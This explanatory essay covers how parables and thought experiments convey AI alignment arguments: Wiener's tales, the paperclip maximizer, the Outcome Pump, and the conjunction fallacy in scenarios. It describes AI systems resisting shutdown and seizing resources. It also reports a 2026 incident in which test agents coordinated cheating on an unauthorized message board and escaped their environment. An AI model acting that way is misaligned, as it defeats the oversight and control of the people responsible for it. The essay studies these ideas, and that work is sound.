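# Parables, stories and scenarios as explanations of AI alignment arguments

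## How an alignment argument becomes a story

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. People have explained it with stories for as long as they have worried about it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used fairy tales in 1960. The best-known example is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem full time, has written parables, dialogues and novels about it. In 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, which describes, with dates, how the next few years could go. Many people encounter these stories before the arguments behind them, and some never encounter the arguments.

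A story can help a reader understand a claim and check it against a case. It can also replace the claim, so that the reader remembers a genie, for example, but not the reasoning. Telling which has happened requires a plain statement of the claims.

### The claims

Outer alignment means choosing a training goal that matches what people want. Suppose a company trains an assistant to earn high ratings from customers, and customers give high ratings to flattery. The assistant will learn to flatter customers even though nothing went wrong in the training, because the company picked the wrong goal.

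Inner alignment means getting a trained system to adopt the goal its developers trained it on. Suppose they reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and in every training maze the exit is a green door. The program may learn to head for green doors instead of exits, and nobody will notice until it is run in a maze where a green door isn't the exit.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and added that the inner problem arises only if training produces a mesa-optimizer, a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. If training doesn't produce one, even a somewhat wrong training goal may do less harm, because the system might not push it to extremes. This possibility is hard to tell as a story, because a story needs a character who wants something.

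The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a system could have all of these without finding sand-counting pointless. The thesis is about what is possible, not how easy it would be to give a very intelligent system a particular goal. Bostrom also allows some exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

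Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give reasons for the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The sand-counter cannot finish if someone turns it off, and neither can a machine computing digits of pi. Both have a reason to prevent that, even if neither values its own survival. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who published the underlying idea before Bostrom, called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom objects that the word suggests an inner urge, which the argument does not contain. He points out that filing a tax return serves nearly all of a person's other aims, yet nobody has a drive to do it.

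### Four forms

A parable is a short invented story that conveys one general claim. The *Parables & Fables* page of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, lists both Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* and *The Emperor's New Clothes*. Most of a parable's details don't have to be realistic, so readers can accept the claim of *The Emperor's New Clothes* even if no real emperor would be fooled by such tailors.

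A thought experiment, such as the paperclip maximizer, is an imagined case that tests a claim or draws out its consequences. Details matter more here because the reader is supposed to judge whether the consequence follows, and changing one condition may change the answer.

A scenario, such as *AI 2027*, is a detailed, step-by-step account of how future events could go. Readers may well ask how likely a scenario is, a question that would make little sense for a parable.

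Some stories retell a real incident. A model does something odd in a test, and the episode gains a plot as writers retell it in one article after another. There is a record of the original test, so readers can look up what the researchers set up and what the model did.

People often mix these forms, and one person may defend a story as a parable while another attacks it as a forecast. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, is more careful than most. It files King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and some golem legends under outer misalignment, because somebody gets what they literally asked for. It treats Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films, as a partial illustration of instrumental convergence, because Skynet fights back when people try to disable it. It asks readers to take all of these as illustrations rather than arguments. The site has no old fable for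 inner alignment, and it is hard to think of one, because inner misalignment needs a training process in which the system learns something other than its intended task, whereas a genie takes the wisher's words as its task from the start.

### Wiener's fairy tales

In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

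Wiener argues that a machine that works faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone knows to switch it off. He illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and cannot stop it. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the counter-spell, he might have drowned first. Wiener then gives an everyday modern equivalent, in which someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and unsalable bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

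Wiener then uses the tale of the broom to make a different point, grouping it with other stories in which magic carries out requests literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as a payment from the company in whose factory his son has just died. A few lines later, Wiener makes the general claim that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they need to make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want.

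That claim has two conditions: the machine has the wrong purpose, and nobody can stop it. A fairy-tale wish usually comes true all at once, so the reader has no reason to notice that the second condition is separate. *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), by Wiener, explains that people mostly get what they want by feedback. They compare each intermediate result with what they had hoped for, and turn back if it looks bad. The danger grows when nobody can inspect the process until the end. Wiener would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over. The second condition matters a great deal today because developers test and retrain their systems many times, and people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about how much protection that gives, a question the monkey's paw story doesn't help answer.

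The tales also fit the claim less well than Wiener suggested. One of his examples of literal-minded magic is the genie whom a fisherman frees in the *Arabian Nights*, but that genie acts from malice. He has vowed to kill the man who frees him, and better wording would not have helped. In Jacobs's story, as Wiener retells it, the holy man enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate. Wiener had to replace that moral about accepting one's lot with his own.

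His war game works better because it involves no magic or ill will, and a reader can check every step. He reasoned that a machine built to decide when to launch nuclear weapons would have to train on simulated wars, because it could not train on real ones. If the rules for winning leave out national survival, the machine may win by those rules even though the country is destroyed.

### The case for being specific

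Yudkowsky's *SotW: Be Specific* (2012) is one of the fuller defenses of concreteness in this literature, though its subject is clear thinking in general. It opens with two startup investors questioning a founder on stage about what the founder's matchmaking software could do that a friend's introduction could not. The founder replied that it provided "the better connections for people". Yudkowsky points out that the phrase also describes Facebook, and Western Union in the days of the telegram.

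Yudkowsky borrows the image of a "ladder of abstraction" from the writer S. I. Hayakawa. Answering "What is red?" with "a color" moves up the ladder, and telling the person to go and look at a fire truck moves down it. He advises writers to open with the example and generalize afterward. He guesses that the example needs enough detail for the listener to check the disputed point against it. One can show that 7 times any positive whole number below 5 is less than 50 by reasoning from the rules of arithmetic, or by listing the cases: 7, 14, 21 and 28.

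The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Yudkowsky quotes, tested mathematicians' theorems by building an example in his head as they explained them. He imagined a ball, which changed color and grew hair as they added conditions. If the conclusion didn't hold for that ball, he told them the theorem was false. Testing an argument is about the best thing an example can do for it, but this depends on who makes up the example. Feynman built his own from the stated conditions and tried to disprove the theorem with it, whereas the reader of a parable gets an example that the arguer chose, presumably because it supports the argument.

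Yudkowsky's *Extensions and Intensions* (2008) similarly argues that a speaker can define a word with other words or by pointing at instances, but that neither method is enough alone. Someone told that a tiger is a dangerous yellow-and-black striped animal may picture a giant hornet. If they are instead shown a single tiger and hear the word "tiger", they may think it means "yellow thing". Yudkowsky therefore recommends using both methods. It follows that a person understands an abstract definition only when they can say what would count as an instance and what would not. For example, someone who can recite the definition of inner alignment does not yet understand it if they cannot describe a system that was given a good training goal and learned a different one.

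*Be Specific* shows how little a single example settles by counting the possible rules for when to play tennis. If days are sorted by weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), temperature (cool, hot) and timing (weekday, weekend), there are 12 kinds of day. A rule marks each kind as good or bad for tennis, so there are 2 to the 12th power, or 4,096, possible rules. Learning that one sunny, cool weekend day was good for tennis rules out half of them and leaves 2,048. A reader given one parable without commentary is in a similar position, because the story fits many general claims besides the one its author meant to convey. The author can narrow these down by stating the claim outright, or by adding a second story that differs from the first in a way that rules out some of the other claims.

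None of this is experimental evidence. Yudkowsky reports only one trial, in which a colleague taught specificity at a camp by having people name examples of a category. The colleague found that the unit didn't seem to work, but the participants picked up the skill anyway because the instructors kept asking them to be more specific.

### The case against fictional evidence

Five years before he advised people to open with an example, Yudkowsky wrote what became the standard warning about stories, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). It is part of the Sequences, his essays of 2006 to 2009 on reasoning and AI. He complains that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people answered more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Fictional evidence means events in a story that people treat as if they were observations of the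 world. He had used the phrase since a talk in 2003, according to the entry *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* on LessWrong, the website that hosts his essays.

Part of Yudkowsky's complaint is that storytellers pick events that make a good story. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch, even though this may be more probable than heroes beating back an invasion. Correcting for a taste for drama would not be enough, because a story also has no way to express uncertainty. A character may be ignorant of the facts, but the author has to decide what they are. Yudkowsky shows this with a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien ship, carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%.

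He also worries about where a discussion starts. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. In his illustration, a future as specific as *The Matrix* starts at odds of 2 to the 100th power to one against. It takes 98 bits of evidence to bring the odds to four to one against, where the possibility becomes worth considering, and five more to make them eight to one in favor. Nearly all of this evidence is needed to pick that possibility out from the others, and a person who begins by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step. Starting with the film also leads people to ask who would win a war between humans and machines rather than how many kinds of mind someone could build.

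The essay also describes how films can influence people who don't believe them. Hardly anyone believes the *Terminator* films, and no one hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of their nuclear war. Yet people ask "But didn't that lead to nuclear war?" as if the war had happened on another planet. Yudkowsky writes that the movie "is not believed, but it is cognitively available". He once made a similar mistake himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain-computer interfaces would not add much intelligence, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character did not exist. The character's misfortunes are not evidence, though Vinge's choice to write him that way might count slightly as one thoughtful man's guess.

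If this is right, a disclaimer does little good, because readers already know that the story is invented. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed something similar with numbers. They asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, just after a wheel of fortune had stopped at either 65 or a much lower number. The median guess was 45 after the high number and 25 after the low one, although everyone had watched the wheel spin. Marsh and Fazio (2006) tested fiction more directly in *Learning errors from fiction*. They warned students that the stories they were about to read contained factual errors, but the students relied on the stories just as much. Easier stories, which should have left students more attention for catching mistakes, did not help either. A third experiment reduced the effect without eliminating it. The errors were about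 fairly well-known facts, which are very different from beliefs about the future of AI, so the result supports Yudkowsky's suspicion but doesn't settle it.

His two positions are compatible because an example can show what a claim means but not that it is true. Readers go wrong when they mistake the feeling of finally understanding a claim for a reason to believe it.

### Ten likely steps

Scenarios have an additional problem: several events together are never more probable than any one of them. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. At 80% a step, it is about 11%. Each step may seem likely to a reader who considers them one at a time, and each added detail makes the story easier to picture.

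Tversky and Kahneman tested this on professionals at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 and published the results in 1983. Yudkowsky retold the experiment in *Conjunction Fallacy*, another essay in the Sequences. The 115 participants were mostly analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union sometime in 1983. Another estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations that year. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale from "less than .01%" to "50% or more".

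| Event | Average estimate (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| Suspension of relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | 0.22% |
| Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30% drop in US oil consumption | 0.36% |

People judged the longer story more than three times as likely as the shorter one that it includes. A plausible cause makes an outcome easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people start with how likely the outcome is given the cause, then fail to adjust for how likely the cause is.

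No forecaster in this design contradicted himself, because nobody saw both versions. Someone who had not thought of Poland could sensibly raise an estimate on being reminded of it. The mistake would then belong to the group that saw only the outcome and failed to imagine how it might come about. That reading is fairly favorable to scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

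The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has raised a different objection, that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins examines this objection in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support it. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. That fell to 25% when students were asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader can apply the same method to a scenario by picturing a hundred futures and counting how many are left after each step.

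### Many routes to one outcome

The conjunction rule counts against a particular story much more than against the general claim it illustrates. Suppose there are ten independent ways for people to lose control of an AI system, each with a 10% chance. A story about any one of them will probably not come true, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 minus 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 65%. People tend to overestimate the probability that every step in a long chain happens and underestimate the probability that at least one of many alternatives does, and a storyteller can only tell the chain. So a critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one scenario and gets a tiny number has shown that the scenario is unlikely, but may not have weakened the general claim.

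Anyone who replies that "this is only one of many ways it could happen" has to describe the other ways, however, and the 65% depends on those ways being independent. Suppose instead that all ten require the same step, such as a system coming out of training with a goal that its developers did not intend. If that step has a 20% chance of happening, the ten routes together have at most a 20% chance, and adding more stories that require the same step does not raise that limit.

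## The paperclip maximizer and its two meanings

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI system, far more intelligent than any person, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns steel into paperclips, then moves on to other materials. It resists anyone who tries to switch it off or change its goal, because either would mean fewer paperclips. Eventually it uses up the Earth and expands into space. People die because it takes what they need to live or uses the atoms in their bodies.

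The story doesn't explain how the system got this goal. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the two people with a claim to have invented the story, give different answers.

### Who thought of it

The earliest known mention of the paperclip maximizer is in Yudkowsky's message of March 11, 2003, to Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. He wrote that the hostile AIs he had in mind might have nothing in common with people except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole moral makeup. He didn't present the paperclips as a new idea.

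Bostrom presented his version at a conference in Baden-Baden from July 28 to August 2 of the same year, and put the paper on his website within days. Authors usually submit conference papers months ahead, so he may have written his before March. He cites Yudkowsky on two other subjects but credits nobody for the paperclip example.

Yudkowsky said on a podcast in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find a still earlier message of his. He remembered describing in it an AI that escapes its makers' control and finds that tiny paperclip-shaped molecules satisfy its goal most efficiently. In 2026 a LessWrong user had the AI model Claude search the archives of Extropians and of SL4, a list that Yudkowsky founded. Claude found no mention before March 2003. It is still unclear who thought of the example first, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom knew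 each other's work and either could have heard it from the other. If the lost message says what Yudkowsky remembers, it would also be the only evidence from the time for the meaning he now gives the story.

### A bad goal or a different one

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses paperclips twice. They first appear in a list of ways a superintelligence might differ from people, as an example of a completely arbitrary goal, and he doesn't say where the goal came from. Later he describes how a project could go wrong if well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake" when they design the system's goals, which could lead to a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. He warns people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it.

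This is a failure of outer alignment because Bostrom assumed that designers would specify the machine's motives, so a wrong goal would be a mistake in something a programmer wrote. He recommended giving the machine one explicit top goal. A system with goal X will not willingly change it to Y, since that would make X less likely, so a friendly system would stay friendly.

Yudkowsky has since said that the lesson he intended was about a failure of inner alignment, in which developers try to give a system one goal but training produces another that looks random to them. In 2018 he described the objects as "tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip" rather than office paperclips. They are tiny because a system that scores one point per object gets the most points by making the smallest objects that still count. He doesn't insist on their size, and says giant mechanical clocks would serve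 the argument equally well. When asked how likely an uncontrolled superintelligence was to spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles, he guessed about one in four, and said he could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Neither text from 2003 contains this lesson. Yudkowsky may well have had it in mind, but readers could not have learned it from his March message. He has also described the original meaning more broadly, saying that if people hand the future to just any superintelligence, the thing it wants most may be worthless to us. This broader meaning applies however the system got its goal, so it includes Bostrom's example of careless programmers.

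### Ten paperclips

The difference matters because the two failures need different remedies. Suppose a company trains an AI system to fill orders for office supplies and tells it to deliver as many paperclips as possible. When a customer wants ten paperclips, the system sends a thousand, because a thousand scores higher than ten, and starts looking for steel to make more.

Asking for ten paperclips, the obvious fix, may not be enough. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025) retells a variant in which an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but because it can never be completely sure that it counted correctly, it converts the solar system into equipment for counting them again. So the company also has to limit the resources the system may use on an order, and perhaps a good deal else. This may be hard,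 but the company only has to write a better goal. If it succeeds, and the system adopts that goal, the customer gets ten paperclips.

Now suppose the company wrote a good goal from the start. During training, the system received one "delivered" tag for every order it filled correctly, and it came to value the tags. Nobody noticed, because filling orders correctly was the only way to get them. Then the company gives it control of the printers, so it can print tags without filling orders.

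| Goal the company wrote | If the system adopts that goal | If the system has learned to value tags |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Paperclips without limit | Tags without limit |
| Ten paperclips, at a limited cost | Ten paperclips | Tags without limit |

Rewriting the goal again would not fix the problem in the right-hand column, because the system already got full marks on the good version. The company would need training cases in which tags and deliveries don't match, or a way to find out what the system has learned to value.

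*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post, draws the same contrast with a man named John and an AI named Mary. In the usual telling, John asks for as many paperclips as Mary can get, and she sounds like an evil genie who would have behaved if he had worded his request better. In the other version, he asks for ten paperclips, or for a vacation in Bali, but she ignores him and makes mountains of paperclips.

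### The factory version and the new name

In the version most people know, an AI is given a badly chosen order. Yudkowsky says people imagine that the first really capable AI appears in a paperclip factory and, because machines carry out orders mechanically, does what its owners intended but to excess. Recent retellings often keep the order but drop the factory. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, asks readers to imagine that "we program a superintelligent AI to optimize the production of paperclips", and compares the AI's victims to King Midas's loved ones, who turned to gold.

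This version may lead readers to dismiss the whole worry as silly because, as several LessWrong users have pointed out, nobody is going to tell a superintelligence to maximize the supply of paperclips. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), written for a general audience, grants that nobody will build such a machine but says the story is about powerful optimization in general.

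In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that the popular lesson was "false and not valuable". One LessWrong user wondered why he had waited so long. At the time, LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom with the first description. By April 2023 its editors had turned it into the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, which credits Yudkowsky with the first mention and has a historical note about the lesson he intended.

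The editors revised only part of the entry. It defines the system as one that maximizes molecular squiggles, but a few lines later it refers to paperclips. It still concludes that a safe AI would need its makers to program it with human values or the ability to infer them. That advice is about choosing a goal, whereas the new name was supposed to draw attention to the other problem.

Some users objected that the editors were rewriting history. They argued that the paperclip maximizer, as people actually used it, was a separate idea with its own lesson, and that a shared origin did not justify replacing one with the other. One user thought the paperclip story worked well for newcomers and asked where anyone had shown that squiggles were the likelier outcome. The objectors are right about the history, since Bostrom's reading appeared in print in 2003 and the evidence for Yudkowsky's comes from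 years later. One advantage of the new name is that readers are unlikely to assume someone asked the AI to make squiggles.

Another user blamed the repetition of a single example. The user argued that if people had used several different examples, readers could have worked out what they had in common and caught a misunderstanding of one by comparing it with the others.

### What the story gets across

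The story conveys the orthogonality thesis very well, largely because paperclips are so dull. The Alignment Forum entry contrasts them with curing cancer or winning wars, goals that readers have feelings about. Readers have no such feelings about paperclips, so the only thing left to argue about is whether a very intelligent system could have the goal of making them.

Some critics say a highly intelligent system could not have such a goal. Heylighen cites several, including Bill Hibbard, who object that turning everything into paperclips is hardly a sign of intelligence. The usual answer is that it would be stupid for a person, who also wants love and variety, but a system without those wants loses nothing by its own standards. This answer is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. Salib and Goldstein point out that the classic case for alarm needs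 a stronger premise, roughly that an AI's goal is a random draw from all possible goals and that few of those are compatible with human survival. The paperclip story can't establish that premise because it describes only one possible machine.

The story also shows how a machine could kill everyone without malice, which the *Terminator* films do not. Instrumental convergence is harder to explain with this story alone, because it is a claim about many different goals and the story has only one. It helps to add a second story in which a machine with an unrelated goal also takes over the planet. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

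The short version of the story doesn't explain why the system is so capable. Bostrom argued separately that a superintelligence could improve its own code, that anyone could copy it cheaply, and that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. In the Alignment Forum entry, the system either raises its own intelligence because that leads to more paperclips, or takes over a heavily automated society by some fairly narrow trick. In the short version, the machine seizes the Earth in the second or third sentence, with no argument for readers who doubt that software could do so.

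The short version also leaves out how the AI got its goal, which is why two incompatible accounts of the story could develop. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the reader can see where things went wrong. Designers want an AI to make people happy, but it uses smiles as the measure of happiness and fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces.

### Does it fit language models?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing long before language models, which first learn by predicting text that people wrote. Salib and Goldstein argue that a system built by imitation will tend to pick up roughly human goals along with human reasoning. Such a system also doesn't seem to maximize anything, and they find it hard to imagine a chatbot "neurotically counting and recounting the pile of paperclips it has fetched for its user".

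Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. It counts error as bias when a model gives the same wrong answer on every run, and as variance when the answers scatter. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so a paperclip maximizer would score close to zero. The effect of model size varied across experiments, but on every task and frontier model measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. This counts against the picture of a model that homes in on some alien goal as it thinks for longer. But the finding is about shares of error, and a small share of steady, purposeful failures could still include the worst ones.

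Heylighen goes further and argues that the scenario cannot happen. Living things value their own survival because they evolved to, whereas a language model takes its goals from its users' prompts and has no drive of its own. It also absorbs human values from the same text that gives it knowledge, so it doesn't gain intelligence without gaining those values too. A machine with intelligence but without such values would have too many possible actions to evaluate, because no physical computer could calculate a realistic measure of value for all of them.

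The point about drives doesn't apply to instrumental convergence, which requires no urge to survive. The point about computation rules out perfect maximizers, but a system can pursue a goal with shortcuts, as people do. In 2026, more than 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing set up an unauthorized message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environment. OpenAI had accidentally given them tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated and called the incident a demonstration of instrumental convergence. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, noted that the agents worked to get better internet access because it might be useful later. The agents had no strange final goal, so the incident suggests that AI systems can gather resources as the paperclip story describes without having one.

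Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known recent criticism in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He says pessimists tacitly assume that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and must pursue it by calculating consequences. Anthropic's researchers find instead that a model learns a range of humanlike characters from text, and that later training selects among them. He still thinks misalignment is a real danger, because models behave in many strange ways and some of those could prove both persistent and destructive.

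Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes his answer, in which a system gives 2 points to a paperclip, 3 to a staple and 1,000 to a giant mechanical clock. If a paperclip and a staple each take a gram of steel and a clock takes a ton, a gram earns 2 points as a paperclip, 3 as a staple and a thousandth of a point as part of a clock, so all the steel becomes staples. If extra staples are worth less and less, the system moves on to whatever loses its value most slowly. Either way, nothing is left over for people, and the story has one goal only because that makes it easier to tell.

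The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a system that adds up points and picks the action with the highest total. Amodei also doubts this assumption, and that doubt is the more important half of his complaint. Mowshowitz replies that power is useful to an agent with almost any values, including one that follows rules or tries to be virtuous. He expects the messy psychology of current models to disappear as their limitations do.

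In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that we should expect artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless. He grants that today's language models are not. In his view, an AI can do impressive things in only two ways, by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result. Language models mostly imitate, and the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless. He says search is ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it, because search turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes argues that imitation cannot reach superintelligence, so developers will either add much more search to language models or replace them with something else.

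AI systems have since gone well beyond what people had already worked out, and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But Byrnes's test is harder. He imagines sealing millions of models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have built new sciences as humanity did.

A commenter replied that developers increasingly train language models by rewarding results, and that a model that starts from imitation might keep humanlike goals as it learns to search. Salib and Goldstein are less sure, because reasoning models get a second round of training that rewards correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, much as developers trained the game-playing program AlphaZero. They think this could push the models back toward the alien behavior in the old story.

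## The Hidden Complexity of Wishes and the dispute over its point

Most tellings of the paperclip story don't show how the machine got its goal. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), another essay in the Sequences, shows a person writing a goal in a hurry and getting it wrong. A fire has trapped the person's elderly mother in a building. The person is outside in a wheelchair, with nobody close enough to hear a shout for help, but has an Outcome Pump, a pocket-sized device that makes a chosen outcome more likely.

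People still argue about what this parable means. Some took it to predict that AI systems would have trouble understanding what people want, and they counted it against Yudkowsky when language models turned out to understand quite well. He says the parable was never about whether AI systems would understand what people want.

### How the pump works

The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin, specifies heads and flips, the coin comes up heads. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, so it only selects among things that could have happened without it. If the user asks for something too unlikely, the pump breaks down first.

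The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. An outcome then becomes the real future only if it happens and the pump doesn't reset, so its final chance is proportional to its original chance times one minus its reset probability. If outcome i has original chance p_i and reset probability r_i, then:

final chance of i = p_i(1 − r_i) ÷ the sum of p_j(1 − r_j) over all outcomes j

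Suppose the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails. The probability of heads without a reset is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the probability of tails without a reset is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of tails.

Yudkowsky's other example is a machine that spits out money. The user sets a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, with lower probabilities for larger sums. A $10 outcome then has a 1 in 100 million chance of avoiding a reset and a $100 outcome has a 1 in 10 million chance, so $100 gets ten times the weight. This lets the user push for as much money as possible without knowing the most the machine could pay. But the original chances still matter. If the machine was a thousand times as likely to pay $10 as $100, it is still a hundred times as likely to do so with the pump running, so the user needs a steeper scale.

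### The wish and its patches

The pump doesn't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and can match patterns. The user holds up a photo of their mother's head and shoulders, has the pump pick out the attached body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes, and her shattered body flies out at high speed.

Yudkowsky gives no numbers for the fire, but some invented ones show how this can happen.

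| Outcome | Original chance | Chance of no reset | Final chance | Final chance if the user bans explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 98.89% | 1 in a trillion | 0.0009% | 0.009% |
| She falls from a window | 1% | 1 in a million | 9% | 91% |
| Someone carries her out | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 0.9% | 9% |
| The building explodes | 0.01% | 1 in a thousand | 90% | 0% |

The explosion starts as the least likely outcome, but it moves her so much farther than the others that it becomes the most likely. The pump only multiplies two numbers. It isn't clever, and it has no ill will, unlike the fisherman's genie in Wiener's article.

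The last column shows the effect of the obvious patch. In the parable, the user rules out futures in which the building's materials spread over too much space, and the mother then falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. With these numbers, banning falls as well would get her carried out, but only because the table has just four rows. A real fire could go in countless ways. Yudkowsky imagines the user adding exclusions for walls that crumble until the building no longer has boundaries, and for a rescue worker who takes out the body after the fire has burned down. The mother could also come out alive but horribly burned, or someone else could die in the rescue.

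The pump has a safety feature, the Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain. In the parable, the user reaches for the button after the explosion, but a flaming beam falls from the sky and kills them. The button only gets rid of futures in which the user presses it, so it doesn't prevent one in which the user dies first.

Several LessWrong users tried to repair this. One suggested reversing the button, so that the pump resets unless a satisfied user later enters a long password. This is an improvement because a dead user can't enter a password. The same person admitted that the pump might rewire the user's brain to hate their mother, but thought a proper rescue far more likely. Another wanted the genie to describe its plan and accept corrections before acting. This is close to Wiener's advice about feedback and would help with many machines, but the Outcome Pump has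 no plan to describe.

### How much a wish leaves out

"Get my mother out of the building" sounds safe because people don't consider the plans they would hate. Yudkowsky gives a real example from biology. Some early biologists thought that if evolution favored groups with small populations, individuals would hold back from breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves.

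People would reject a plan to blow up a burning building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die and don't want that, not because their brains store a rule against it. A user who bans bad outcomes one at a time is trying to write down the result of every such judgment in advance. Yudkowsky compares this to programming a machine to add by entering "fifteen plus fifteen equals thirty" and then every other sum.

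His general claim uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. He argues that a program that reproduced all of a person's judgments would be finite but long, and that no short goal, such as maximizing happiness, could replace it. The user also can't predict which of their values a particular rescue will affect. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He later guessed that the values might come to tens of thousands of bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but said that anything between a hundred and a billion bits would pose much the same problem.

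The claim that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe seems too strong for weak genies. A pump that broke down whenever someone asked for an outcome less likely than one in a thousand would never produce most of the strange outcomes, so a modest list of bans might be enough. The claim is more convincing for a genie that can produce almost any outcome, however unlikely.

One commenter made a different objection, that a genie doesn't need to share the user's values if it wants to do what the user means. Yudkowsky allows for something like this at the start of the essay, where he describes a safe kind of genie that you can tell "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". That wish is short, but it works only if the genie already wants to grant it in the right spirit, and the parable doesn't explain how to get such a genie.

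### What Barnett claimed

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would not have suggested blowing up the building. Some people concluded from this that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, had been wrong about how hard alignment is. Its researchers answered that they had doubted anyone could get an AI to care about human values, and had never doubted that it could understand them.

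Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepted this answer but argued that it left out what he calls value identification, which means producing a function that people can use to find out how good any outcome is. An AI that understands human values isn't enough for this, because it might lie or stay silent. Value identification also doesn't make an AI care about the function's outputs.

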